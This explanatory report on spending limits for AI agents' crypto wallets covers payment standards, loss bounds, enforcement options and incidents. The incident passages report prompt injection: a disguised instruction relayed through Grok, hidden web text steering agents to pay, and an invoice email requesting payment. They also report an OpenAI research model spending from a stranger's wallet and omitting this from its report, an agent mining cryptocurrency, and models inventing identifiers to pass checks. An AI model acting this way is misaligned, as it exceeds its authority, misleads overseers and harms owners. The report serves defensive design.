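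Some x402 payments also bypass the account's payment code. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes one common method, in which the agent signs an authorisation that names the recipient, the amount and a time window. Anyone can submit it to the USDC contract, which checks the signature and moves the money itself. A daily total kept in the account's payment code would not include that payment. The owner therefore needs a wallet that won't accept such signatures from the session key, or one that counts each payment before signing the authorisation.

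### Asking for a permission and using it

The owner needs a way to attach limits to the agent's key. Ethereum's *ERC-7715*, a draft standard, defines how a program can ask a wallet for permissions. The operator's software might ask for permission to spend up to 500 USDC a day until 31 December. The wallet displays the request, and the owner approves it, refuses it or, if the request allows this, changes the amount. The software then has to read the reply to see what the owner granted.

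ERC-7715 fully defines only one rule, an expiry time. It leaves spending limits and other restrictions to further standards, so an owner who wants an agent to pay only three suppliers needs a wallet that supports that restriction.

MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* documents a working version of such limits in a widely used wallet. In its main example, a user lets an application spend 10 USDC a day for a month. The application uses a separate session account that holds no tokens, so the money stays with the user until each payment.

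Ethereum's *ERC-7710* covers the next stage, in which the agent uses the permission. The standard calls the permission a delegation, and the agent redeems it as follows:

1. The agent sends the delegation and the payment it wants to make to a smart contract called the delegation manager.
2. The delegation manager checks that the delegation is genuine, still valid and issued to this agent.
3. In MetaMask's implementation, the delegation manager also calls a separate small contract for each restriction, such as the amount, the recipient or the time. These contracts run before and after the payment, and any of them can cancel it.
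4. If the delegation is valid, the manager calls the owner's account, which makes the payment.

An agent can't assume that a delegation still works, because the owner may have revoked it. ERC-7710 recommends simulating each payment before sending it, but warns that the delegation can become invalid between the simulation and the payment.

You et al. worked out what a permission must contain to keep an agent within its owner's wishes even if the agent, the supplier and every intermediary are dishonest. It must fix the recipient, cap the total, and limit when the money can move. Many common permissions fail to limit the timing. For example, an owner can sign a "permit" that lets a supplier collect 25 USDC and has a Friday deadline, but the deadline applies only to registering the permit. After that, the supplier's right to take the 25 USDC has no end date, and the supplier can send the money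 to any address. In their tests, such a transfer still worked 30 days after the owner's time limit.

The researchers generated 2,130 signed permissions and payments and ran them against the contracts that would carry them out. Of these, 1,680 allowed something the owner had not approved. Simulating the intended payment, as many wallets do, missed half of the 1,680. The researchers' checker, which calculates everything a signed permission or payment could allow, caught all of them and rejected none of the 450 acceptable ones. Because they wrote both the checker and most of the attacks, they also used an independent tool to generate more.

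One restriction can also depend on another. If a delegation fixes the recipient's address but lets the agent choose the function, the agent can call "approve" instead of "transfer". The recipient then gets a standing right to take the money and send it anywhere. The recipient restriction works only if "transfer" is the only function allowed.

### The fields of a policy

Cronian and Johnson (2026), in *ERC-8196*, define a standard set of rules for an agent's wallet. Ethereum lists the standard as final, which means that its text is settled, not that many wallets use it. The owner registers a policy, the agent signs each action, and the wallet carries out the action only if it fits the policy. For the purchasing agent, the main fields might look like this:

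| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent address | The agent's session key | No other key can use this policy |
| Allowed actions | "transfer" | The agent can't trade or lend the money |
| Allowed contracts | The USDC contract | The agent can't call other contracts |
| Blocked contracts | None | Excludes named contracts |
| Maximum value per transaction | See below | Caps a single payment |
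| Maximum value per day (optional) | See below | Caps the day's total |
| Valid after | 1 October | The policy doesn't work earlier |
| Valid until | 31 December | The policy stops working |

A policy also sets the highest ERC-8126 risk score at which the wallet will act for the agent. An earlier draft that Ethereum published required an ERC-8004 registry entry too, but the final version does not.

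The value limits are in wei, the smallest unit of ether, but the purchasing agent pays in USDC. A USDC transfer normally sends no ether, so a wallet that checks only the ether amount against the limit would allow a USDC payment of any size. The wallet has to read the USDC amount from the data in the agent's request, and the standard doesn't explain how.

Limiting payments to the three suppliers raises a similar problem. When the agent pays in USDC, it calls the USDC contract, and the supplier's address is in the call's data. The list of allowed contracts therefore doesn't restrict who gets paid. ERC-8196 has no field for recipients, so a wallet would need an extra rule to restrict them.

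A complete check for the purchasing agent could look like this:

```
pay(key, token, recipient, amount):
    rule = rules[key]
    refuse unless rule exists and is not revoked
    refuse unless rule.start <= now <= rule.end
    refuse unless token is USDC
    refuse unless recipient is in rule.suppliers
    refuse if amount > rule.max_per_payment
    if today is not rule.day:
        rule.day = today
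        rule.spent = 0
    refuse if rule.spent + amount > rule.max_per_day
    rule.spent = rule.spent + amount
    transfer amount of token to recipient
```

When the contract refuses a payment, it cancels the whole call, including any change to the day's total. It must also read the token, recipient and amount from the payment it is about to make, not from the agent's description of it.

This check doesn't depend on the agent's model, instructions, tools or memory. The same rules apply if the operator replaces the model or a thief copies the session key. A new model can't spend more than the 500 USDC limit, though it may spend that money badly.

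### A smart contract, a company's server or an enclave?

Many wallets for agents apply limits before a transaction is signed instead of on the blockchain. In Circle's agent wallets, the owner sets maximum amounts per transaction, day, week and month, and can restrict recipients and contracts. Circle rejects any request from the agent that exceeds a limit. If the owner sets no custom limit, the agent can spend up to 100 USDC a month. Circle checks only the requests that go through it, so a supplier that already has the right to take money from the wallet can do so without being checked.

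Alchemy's *Agent wallets* (2026) compares several providers. Alchemy sells agent wallets, so its recommendations aren't neutral, but its own products include both kinds of enforcement. Coinbase keeps the private keys in enclaves and sets caps per session and per transaction that the agent can't change. Turnkey keeps the keys and enforces the rules inside an enclave, and Crossmint puts the rules in a smart contract.

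Software running alongside the agent can also enforce limits. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a system in which a separate process checks each request and then signs it. Wang warns that the limits are not guaranteed if the agent can reach the signing function directly.

| Where the rules run | Whom the owner has to trust | How the owner stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Smart contract (Crossmint, Alchemy's session keys) | The contract's programmers and anyone who can replace its code | With a transaction, which takes effect once the blockchain includes it |
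| Company's server (Circle, Cobo) | The company, its staff and its login process | At Cobo, by revoking the agent's access, which takes effect on its next request |
| Enclave (Turnkey) | The company that wrote the enclave's code, and the processor's maker | By deleting the agent's access, which takes effect on its next request |
| Software next to the agent (AESP) | Whoever administers that machine | With a signed freeze order from the owner's device |

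The last row is the weakest choice for the purchasing agent. The operator administers the machine and can also change the model and the instructions, so the limit wouldn't reliably bind the operator, whom the owner most needs to restrain. A company's server would bind the operator as long as the company is honest and nobody breaks into its systems. A smart contract would bind both the operator and the wallet company, unless either can change the contract's code. Even with a smart contract, the owner has to trust what the wallet displays when approving the rules, as ERC-7715 acknowledges.

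Hosted checks can also fail because the blockchain can change between the check and the payment. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) calls this state drift. For example, after a check correctly finds that a trade is fair, an attacker can change the price or replace the trading contract's code before the trade goes through. Ghosh proposes working out the acceptable results in advance and having the wallet contract cancel the transaction if the actual result is worse.

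Ghosh tested this on 260 scripted scenarios, 140 of them harmful. In 50 of the harmful ones, an attacker changed something between the check and the transaction. A guard that only simulated the transaction beforehand missed all 50. With the extra checks in the wallet, the attacker gained nothing in any of them. Clean simulations also misled a language model that was reviewing transactions. It approved one attack in all five attempts after seeing a clean simulation, but in only two of five without one. Ghosh designed both the attacks and the defence, so the results show which kinds of attack each check can stop, not how often attacks would succeed in practice.

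State drift matters more for trading agents than for the purchasing agent, which sends a fixed amount of USDC to a fixed address. The extra checks also added a median of 41,000 units of gas to each transaction, which costs about 10 cents when Ethereum's fees are low. That is more than most x402 payments are worth, although other blockchains are often much cheaper.

Using both kinds of check makes sense. A server can refuse suspicious orders and cut off the agent immediately, and the contract's limit still holds if the server fails.

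### How much can the agent spend before someone stops it?

Suppose someone steals the purchasing agent's session key, or text on a web page causes the agent to make payments its owner doesn't want. The owner revokes the key, and the revocation takes effect a time D after the first bad payment. The contract limits spending to C per period T, here 500 USDC per 24 hours. The amount that can leave the account before the revocation takes effect depends on how the contract counts a day.

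A rolling cap limits the total in any 24 hours, whenever they begin. To find the worst case, divide the delay into stretches of length T, starting at the first bad payment. At most C can leave the account in each stretch. The number of stretches is the number of full periods in D, plus one for whatever is left over:

rolling cap: total ≤ C × (⌊D/T⌋ + 1)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. With a delay of 36 hours, D/T is 1.5, which rounds down to 1, so the most that can leave is 500 × 2 = 1,000 USDC. A thief can take this much by spending 500 USDC immediately and another 500 USDC 24 hours later.

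A calendar cap resets at a fixed time, such as midnight. A thief who starts at 23:00 on Monday can spend 500 USDC then, 500 just after midnight and 500 just after the following midnight. The 36 hours end at 11:00 on Wednesday, so the delay has touched three calendar days. In general, a delay can start just before a reset and use up a whole extra period's allowance:

calendar cap: total ≤ C × (⌈D/T⌉ + 1)

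The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For 36 hours, the result is 500 × 3 = 1,500 USDC. You et al. likewise calculate what a periodic permission allows by multiplying the cap by the number of periods the time window touches.

Wallets don't always make clear whether a spending cap applies to a rolling window or to a fixed period that resets. Starknet Agentic's *Agent Account* documents a smart account for agents on the Starknet blockchain. It describes the cap as a rolling 24-hour window but specifies that the period resets after 86,400 seconds. With a 500 USDC cap, a thief could spend 500 USDC just before the reset and another 500 just after it, so the owner should plan for a possible loss of 1,000 USDC. ERC-8196 doesn't define what counts as a day.

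If several keys have separate caps, the owner has to multiply the possible loss per key by the number of keys a thief might control. Three stolen keys with a calendar cap of 500 USDC each could spend 4,500 USDC in 36 hours. The total cannot exceed the money in the account, including any that arrives during the delay. For ten such keys, the formula gives 15,000 USDC, but the purchasing agent's account holds only 10,000.

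The delay includes the time taken to notice the problem, which is usually much longer than the blockchain takes to process a revocation. A few seconds' delay in revoking a capped key matters only if a new spending period begins in that time, because a thief can spend the whole day's allowance in one payment. Revocation speed matters far more for a key without a total cap. Alchemy presents immediate revocation as a major advantage of hosted checks, but its hosted sessions have no cap on total spending. Its session keys can have one, but removing a key takes a transaction.

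An expiry date limits the loss even if the owner never notices the theft and so never revokes the session key. If the key works for only seven days, a thief can spend at most 4,000 USDC under either kind of cap.

A limit on each transaction doesn't stop small losses from adding up. In one of Ghosh's attacks, an attacker led the agent into a series of trades that each lost about 1.8%, within the limit. Without protection, the attacker gained between $5,700 and $10,800. With a budget of $5,000 per session, the attacker gained $4,530 to $4,760 in the nine runs where the trades went ahead, but an attacker who could start new sessions would get a new budget each time. A list of approved contracts stopped the attack completely, but only because the attacker's trading contract wasn't on it.

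### When the bound holds

The formulas apply only to spending the rule covers. A cap on USDC doesn't limit other tokens, and a smart account usually pays its transaction fees in ether. Alchemy offers a separate limit for fees. The Starknet account's rules cap one token per session key, but its sample code lets the key call any contract, so the key could apparently spend the account's other tokens without a limit. The company's standard setup also puts the agent's ERC-8004 token in the same account, so a session key with such broad access might be able to give away the agent's registry entry without spending anything.

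The rule also has to count allowances that can be spent later. Revoking a session key doesn't cancel an allowance the agent has already granted to a supplier. Circle, Alchemy and the Starknet account count an allowance towards the cap when the agent grants it, so the total stays within the cap even if the supplier takes the money weeks later.

These limits work only if the code enforcing them is correct. An outside audit of Ghosh's first version found that it counted the amount the agent meant to pay, not the amount that arrived. If a token charged a transfer fee, an attacker could raise the fee to as much as 90% after the check and collect most of the payment, which would still look normal to the sender. Ghosh fixed the flaw and added the attack to the tests.

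A spending limit on one key works only if the agent or a thief can't reach another key with wider powers. Alchemy's session keys can have a "root" permission that gives full access to the account, which Alchemy calls very dangerous. When an owner turns an ordinary Ethereum account into a smart account, the original private key keeps its full powers. If that key is still in a file on the operator's server, an agent or thief who can read the file can bypass the 500 USDC limit.

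Finally, the agent must not be able to change the rule. In AESP, raising a budget requires the owner's fingerprint or face. Circle emails a code to the address linked to the agent's session before it changes a limit. This works if only the owner reads that mailbox, but a purchasing agent that searches it for invoices might find the code and raise its own limit. A smart contract can require the owner's key to change the rule, but a developer who can upgrade the contract can also replace the rule. The Starknet account delays upgrades, by default for five minutes, which gives the owner little time to notice and cancel one.

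### When an agent has several permissions

An owner may add a second permission without removing the first, perhaps to cover a large order. How the two combine depends on the wallet. Suppose one allows 500 USDC a day, the other allows 2,000, and both cover the same suppliers:

| How the wallet combines them | Example | Most the agent can spend per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every limit must allow the payment | Circle, when a general limit and a limit for one blockchain both apply | 500 USDC |
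| One permission is enough, and all share one total | AESP | 2,000 USDC |
| Each key has its own limit and total | Starknet account with two session keys | 2,500 USDC |

AESP makes eight checks for each policy. It compares the payment with the policy's maximum amount, permitted hours, recipients, blockchains, methods, minimum remaining balance and budget, and it can also require a person to review the agent's first payment. If a payment passes all eight checks under any one policy, AESP approves it. Wang chose this rule so that owners can write a separate policy for each supplier. But an older, looser policy can override a new, strict one. If the owner writes a policy limited to three suppliers but forgets an earlier one that allowed any recipient, the agent can still pay anyone.

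If no policy permits a payment, AESP sends it to the owner for review. Wang recognises that an attacker could send so many requests, for example 50 in half an hour, that the owner starts approving them without reading. A payment the owner approves can exceed every automatic limit, so the loss bound doesn't apply to it.

Single payments can also add up. Suppose the purchasing agent signs an x402 authorisation for 180 USDC, receives no reply from the supplier's website and signs another one. The two authorisations have different nonces, so the supplier can collect both. You et al. therefore add the two amounts together when checking whether a retry stays within what the owner approved. An agent can avoid paying twice by resending the first authorisation, since the USDC contract accepts each one only once.

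## What harm can an agent still do under on-chain limits?

An on-chain limit caps how much an agent can take out of an account by the routes the limit covers. Under the cap, the agent can still overpay, pay twice or buy things nobody needs. It may also hold assets that no rule mentions, and it can do harm without using its wallet. In two incidents in 2026, agents gave away tokens worth six figures on paper, although nobody had stolen a key or found a flaw in a smart contract.

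### Lobstar Wilde

Lobstar Wilde is an AI agent with a wallet on the Solana blockchain and an account on the social network X. Its maker put $50,000 in the wallet and told the agent to have fun. Strangers soon created a token in the agent's name and gave it 5% of the supply. The agent took to buying a few hundred dollars' worth of this token for people who begged it for money. The maker, who writes as pashpashpash, explains in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* what went wrong on 22 February:

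1. The agent's session crashed because a tool name in its history was longer than the AI provider allowed. The maker had to start a new session, without the old conversation.
2. The agent read its old transcripts and picked up its habit of giving tokens away. It didn't pick up that it already held some 52 million of them, because it had never saved that fact to a file.
3. A stranger asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus.
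4. The agent bought about $300 worth of the token. It checked its balance after the purchase instead of before, and took the whole balance for what it had just bought.
5. It sent everything.

The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* attributes the transfer to a misread request. According to its maker, the agent understood the request but was wrong about its own wallet.

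The maker valued the tokens at about $450,000. A CoinDesk report reposted by the exchange MEXC gives $441,788 and quotes the agent's own figure of a quarter of a million. These are paper values, the number of tokens multiplied by a market price. The recipient reportedly sold the tokens, but selling 5% of a young token's supply at once pushes the price down, so he probably received much less. According to the maker, the agent's wallet still held over $300,000 at the end of the day because the publicity brought in trading fees.

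Several ordinary rules would have stopped the transfer or made it smaller:

| Rule | Effect on the transfer |
|---|---|
| Cap on SOL | None, because the agent sent a different token |
| Cap of $500 per transfer | Stops it, if the wallet has a reliable price for a token that is a few days old |
| List of approved recipients | Stops it, along with every other gift to a stranger |
| At most 10% of any balance per transfer | Cuts it to about $45,000 on paper |

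The maker could not have written a cap for this token when setting up the wallet, because the token did not exist yet. The accidental gift was worth about nine times the original deposit, so an owner who deposits only what they can afford to lose may still not know how much will be at stake later.

### Grok and Bankr

Bankr, a trading service, carries out orders that people post on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of xAI's chatbot, Grok. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, someone reportedly sent a Bankr membership token to Grok's wallet and then, on 4 May 2026, got Grok to pass on a disguised instruction. Bankr treated Grok's public reply as an order and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* values the tokens at $155,000 to $200,000.

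BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the gift switched on the wallet's full set of transfer functions. Limits are of little use if a stranger can loosen them by sending a gift. In Wang's AESP, by contrast, any change that widens an agent's powers needs a human's authorisation.

A list of approved recipients would have stopped this transfer, and a spending limit could have reduced it. Bankr's documentation already described such lists, as CryptoSlate points out, but someone had to turn them on. Bankr's developer said that neither Bankr nor xAI staff controlled the wallet, which belonged to whoever controlled Grok's X account. Perhaps nobody thought they were responsible for protecting it.

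An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok for this reason, but a rewrite left that check out. Bankr has since restored a stricter version of the check and added a switch that lets account owners turn off orders from X replies.

About 80% of the funds came back. A group representing DRB holders told BeInCrypto that the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had identified him. Neither the wallet nor the blockchain could have reversed the transfer.

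### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call a program in Bankr's position a confused deputy. It has authority of its own, and someone tricks it into using that authority for them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a company's compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing data.

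Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own and the user's, with no way to state which one it was using. An AI agent is in a worse position because anything it reads can contain a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that its own task was only to read. The finance agent has valid credentials and makes the payment. The payment service can confirm who is calling, but has no way to detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

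*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

A spending limit reduces the authority a confused deputy can misuse, but the deputy can still be tricked into misusing what remains. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an item that both identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it. The purchasing agent could receive a separate permission for each approved invoice, with the supplier and amount fixed. A request in an email would then come with no permission to pay it. This remedy suits an agent that pays bills other people have approved. It helps less when the agent decides what to buy, because whoever misleads the agent can influence that decision too.

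### What the purchasing agent's limits allow

Suppose the purchasing agent can spend up to 500 USDC a day from an account of 10,000 USDC, and can pay only three suppliers. Even if these limits work perfectly, the owner can still lose money in several ways.

The limit restricts how much USDC the agent can spend, but the agent can still overpay. If a supplier charges 500 USDC for a part worth 50 and the agent buys one every day, it will empty a 10,000 USDC account in 20 days and leave the owner with parts worth 1,000 USDC. AESP keeps a separate budget for each asset, so an owner who allows 500 a day in each of two stablecoins has allowed 1,000 a day in total.

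If a wallet only caps the assets its owner has listed, the agent may be able to send all of any other asset the wallet receives. A supplier might pay a refund in another token, or a stranger might send one, as happened to Lobstar Wilde. A wallet that refuses to send unlisted assets avoids this problem.

**Standing approvals.** A new daily limit doesn't cover allowances the owner has already granted. If the owner gave a supplier an allowance of 5,000 USDC last year and forgot about it, the supplier can still collect it directly from the USDC contract, bypassing the limit. The owner has to cancel old allowances before relying on a new limit.

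**Bad prices in permitted trades.** If the owner also lets the agent exchange ether for USDC, an attacker who sees the pending trade can carry out a sandwich attack, trading first to move the price against the agent and then trading back afterwards for a profit. In Ghosh's simulations, an attacker took between $13,300 and $32,300 per scenario from an unprotected wallet. A list of approved exchanges didn't help, because the trades took place on approved exchanges.

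**Sequences of allowed payments.** An agent that has lost its memory could pay the same 400 USDC invoice on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Each payment is within the daily limit, but the owner pays 1,200 USDC for one delivery. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) notes that the spending controls in a new wallet service from the internet company Cloudflare apply to single payments, leaving the application to control sequences of payments. *SoK* lists misuse under valid authorisation among the main open problems in agent payments.

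**Several identities under one principal.** Separate limits for several agents add up, as they do for several keys, but the owner can cap the total by having the agents share one account with a single limit. Suppliers have more trouble enforcing their own limits. If a supplier gives each new agent 100 USDC of credit, a principal who registers 50 agents can borrow 5,000 USDC, because a contract cannot determine that one principal controls all 50 accounts.

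**Faulty code** can let an attacker take a large share of a payment. Ghosh's first version had a transfer-fee flaw, which was fixed by adding a check. When Ghosh switched off that check, all ten attacks of that kind succeeded, and the attacker collected 30% to 90% of each payment.

An agent can also do harm outside the wallet, where on-chain limits don't apply. It could tell a supplier the highest price its owner would pay, agree to a bad contract or order the wrong goods. It could also use resources that belong to someone else. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes an agent called ROME that used processors meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency. A spending limit doesn't prevent that, because mining brings money in.

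An OpenAI research model went further and spent from a stranger's wallet, as Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*. On 26 June, OpenAI asked the model to get a trading app running on the Sepolia test network. It gave the model no funded wallet and no permission to spend, so the limit was effectively zero. After failing to get free test tokens, the model checked 362 addresses whose recovery phrases were public, found one with enough tokens and paid the fees from it. Its logs show that it considered whether it had permission and decided the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It didn't mention the spending in its final report, and OpenAI discovered it only during an audit in September.

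The tokens had almost no real value, so the damage was trivial. But the incident shows that an agent with internet access may get around the limit on one wallet by finding another.

### Rules that no contract can enforce

A smart contract can use only the transaction that calls it and data already on the blockchain, so it cannot check the agent's instructions, the supplier's web page or the goods themselves. Someone can report to the blockchain that a parcel has arrived, but the contract is only as reliable as that report.

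Better information wouldn't solve everything. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. A smart account's checks are of this kind. Schneider proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, a rule is a safety property if every sequence of events x that breaks it has a step n with this property:

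every sequence that begins with the first n steps of x also breaks the rule

Each violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be repaired afterwards. Spending a 501st USDC in one day is an example, but a payment without a delivery is not, because the delivery might still come tomorrow.

| Rule for the purchasing agent | Is it a safety property? | Can a contract enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never spend more than 500 USDC a day | Yes | Yes |
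| Every payment is eventually followed by a delivery | No, because a late delivery could still satisfy it | No |
| Every delivery arrives within seven days of payment | Yes | No, because the contract can't stop time or make the supplier act |
| No supplier can work out the owner's highest price | No, because it depends on how the agent would have behaved with a different price in mind | No |
| No supplier receives money before someone confirms delivery | Yes | Yes, but it has to trust whoever confirms |

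The third row shows that a policy can be a safety property and still not be enforceable. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore separates the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. When a supplier collects an old allowance, the purchasing agent's smart account can only observe it.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's result to AI agents that use tools. A check that runs before each irreversible payment can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, but not a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. An approved payment can't be reversed if the confirmation never arrives, and refusing the payment would also block purchases that the seller was about to confirm. A mechanism that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, such as escrow, does enforce the rule. The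 last row of the table is an escrow rule. It protects the buyer by moving the risk to the supplier, who has to deliver before being paid.

Many of the rules an owner cares about most, such as "buy only what we need" or "pay a fair price", require judgement. Ray's example is a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, which needs a judge, human or automated, to decide what counts as personal data. Any such judge will miss some violations and raise some false alarms. The information available to the judge sets a minimum false-alarm rate for each miss rate, and adding more judges with the same information can't lower it. Guaranteeing very few misses may require blocking everything. Test results from ordinary cases also don't carry over to requests that an attacker has reworded to fool the judge.

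### How far Proof-Gated Signing gets

Ghosh's Proof-Gated Signing is the strongest reply so far to several of these gaps, because it limits the value a wallet can lose instead of the amount of one token. The agent proposes a transaction and a separate guard holds the key. The guard simulates the transaction and calculates two figures:

L = value that left − value that arrived − payments to approved recipients

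V = value that left − payments to approved recipients

L is the loss that the guard can't explain, and V is the amount the agent put into trades and other non-payments. With the settings in Ghosh's experiments, the guard signs only if

L ≤ 3% of V + $25, and the session's losses so far + L ≤ $5,000

If the agent exchanges $10,000 of USDC for ether worth $9,850, the trade passes because the $150 loss is below the $325 the rule allows. If a fake exchange pays out only $100 of ether, the loss is $9,900 and the guard blocks the trade. A payment of 180 USDC to an approved supplier counts as no loss. Because prices are uncertain, the rule has to hold for every price within 0.5% of the reference price.

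Four structural rules cover what the value calculation would miss:

- Money for ordinary accounts goes only to approved recipients, up to a cap for each.
- No untrusted party keeps an allowance after the transaction.
- Contracts that the wallet owns keep their owner.
- Tokens without a known price neither enter nor leave the wallet.

The first rule would have stopped both the Lobstar Wilde and the Bankr transfers, unless the owner had approved those recipients.

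The guard then turns the simulation into conditions for the wallet contract. No more may leave the wallet than left in the simulation, and at least 99% of the simulated incoming amount must arrive. A solver, a program that proves or refutes mathematical statements, checks that every outcome within these bounds satisfies the value rule at every price in the range. The wallet runs the transaction and tests the conditions in one indivisible step, and cancels the whole transaction if any condition fails. Ghosh proves that a completed transaction satisfies the value rule, whatever an attacker changed after the simulation. The proof assumes that the tokens report balances correctly and that the reference prices are right.

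Ghosh's 260 scripted scenarios also allow a comparison with simpler defences:

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios allowed | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 140 | 120 of 120 | $12.18 million |
| List of approved contracts and recipients | 100 | 100 | $558,000 |
| Simulation and rules, but no conditions in the wallet | 81 | 117 | $855,000 |
| Full Proof-Gated Signing | 131 | 117 | $42,000 |

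All nine failures were slow drains of the kind described earlier, which only the session budget limits. Ghosh also tested an attacker who reads the wallet's conditions before the transaction goes through and takes as much as they permit. That attacker made no profit in ten attempts, but only because trading fees exceeded the possible gain. In general, such an attacker could take up to about 1% of what the wallet was due to receive.

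In a further test, two Claude models operated the wallet in ten tasks each, six of which contained planted instructions. Both models ignored a false invoice and a fake exchange. Both proposed a deposit into a fake bridge, which claimed to move money to another blockchain, and the guard refused it. Nothing about the request looked wrong, so the result supports checking effects as well as intentions. However, the guard would also refuse a genuine bridge, because in both cases money leaves the wallet and nothing comes back. An owner who wants to use bridges has to list the genuine ones, and the protection then depends on the list being accurate.

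The purchasing agent would benefit less from the guard than a trading agent would. An overpriced order from an approved supplier counts as an approved payment, so L is zero and only the supplier's cap limits the damage. The guard also doesn't cover signatures that never pass through it as transactions, including the common kind of x402 authorisation. It doesn't track non-fungible tokens, such as the agent's own registry entry, so its value rule doesn't cover them. If the agent can reach the signing key, it can avoid the checks entirely.

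### The cost of tighter rules

An owner can always make a limit stricter without weakening its guarantee, as Schneider observes, but a stricter rule may also forbid harmless actions, or in the extreme case all actions. The approved list in Ghosh's tests blocked 20 of the 120 harmless scenarios because the activity in them wasn't on the list. Proof-Gated Signing blocked three large trades that would have cost between 2.2% and 2.6%, within the 3% allowance, because they might have exceeded it at the worst prices in the range.

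Budgets block more harmless transactions over a longer period. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 harmless transactions, and 183 of the 200 went through. The budget blocked nine, in three of the sessions, because the guard counts ordinary trading costs as losses, which gradually used up the budget. When market prices drifted away from the guard's reference prices, only 155 went through.

Agents may also try to get around a refusal. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a "verifier tax", the reduction in useful work caused by safety checks. It links this to models that invent user identifiers to get past authentication checks and find other unsafe routes once a check blocks the direct one. The OpenAI model that lacked test tokens behaved similarly. An owner who tightens the wallet's rules therefore has more reason to restrict the agent's other tools too.

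*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that fixed checks before each action can raise the share of tasks an agent completes, because they block mistakes that would make a task impossible to complete. A rule against paying the same invoice number twice would probably help the purchasing agent in the same way. It would rarely block a legitimate order and would leave money for the next one. However, the wallet would need the invoice number in each payment request, and an agent that has lost its memory might supply the wrong one.

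Gong recommends keeping fixed limits, such as caps and approved suppliers, close to the wallet and leaving matters of judgement to off-chain software that can refer doubtful cases to a person. Gong also warns that on-chain rules can be too public for institutions. A competitor could learn the purchasing agent's suppliers and budget by reading its contract.

Human approval works best when the agent's total unapproved spending is capped. If the owner must approve only single orders above 200 USDC, a misled agent can still spend the full 500 USDC a day without approval by placing two orders for 200 and one for 100. If the agent may instead spend a total of 200 USDC a day without approval, and up to 500 with it, the most it can spend unapproved in 36 hours under a rolling cap falls from 1,000 USDC to 400. But someone then has to be available whenever the agent needs more than 200 USDC in a day.

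The person also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. The OpenAI model's final report omitted the unauthorised spending, so anyone relying on it would have had no reason to object. For a large order, the owner should see the recipient and amount as the wallet will execute them, and compare them with the purchase request from the staff who need the goods.

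## Can anyone prove which code and model an agent is running?

A supplier can get good evidence of which program is running on a particular computer, and sometimes of which model produced a particular answer. A processor can sign a report about the software it loaded (hardware attestation). An AI company can give a mathematical proof that certain weights produced an answer. An outsider can send the model test questions and compare its responses with known answers. Each method covers only part of the purchasing agent, and none shows how the agent will act on untested input.

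### How hardware attestation works

Suppose the operator runs the purchasing agent in an enclave, and the builder has published the program's source code. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the general procedure. For an order it would go like this:

1. The operator loads the program into the enclave, and the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
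2. The supplier asks the agent to confirm the order and includes a new nonce.
3. The program prepares its answer and asks the hardware for a report. The report contains the measurement and a hash of the question and answer together.
4. The hardware signs the report with a key that the operator can't read. A chain of certificates links this key to the processor's maker or the cloud company, such as Intel or Amazon.
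5. The supplier checks the signature and certificates. It builds the program from the published source code, computes the measurement itself and compares it with the one in the report. Finally, it recomputes the hash of the question and answer.

If everything matches, the published program was running on genuine hardware and gave this answer to this question. The supplier still has to trust whoever made or runs the hardware, but not the operator.

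Like an audit inside an enclave, the measurement does not cover instructions that the operator keeps in a separate file. To cover them, the program can hash its instructions when it reads them and add the hash to every report. A supplier would then notice an edit without seeing the instructions.

### A wallet that pays only for approved code

Suppliers may not bother to check these reports, so an owner may prefer to build the check into the wallet. Acharya (2025), in *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, proposes this as part of a design called TIVA. The wallet, a smart contract, can demand a report with every payment or keep a list of approved enclave keys. With a list, it could work as follows:

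1. The owner stores the measurement of one approved program in the wallet contract.
2. The program starts in an enclave and generates its signing key there. Its report contains the measurement and the matching public key.
3. The contract checks the report, either directly or through an outside service that sends it the result. If the measurement is the approved one, the contract adds the key to its list.
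4. For each payment, the agent signs with that key and attaches the owner's signed approval, for example to buy up to three units of a part at $100 each. The contract pays only if the key is on the list and the payment fits the approval.

An ordinary smart account makes payments requested by any software that has the session key. With TIVA's enclave check, a program that the operator has altered gets a different measurement, so it can't add its own key to the list of approved keys. This works as long as the enclave is secure and the approved program never reveals its key.

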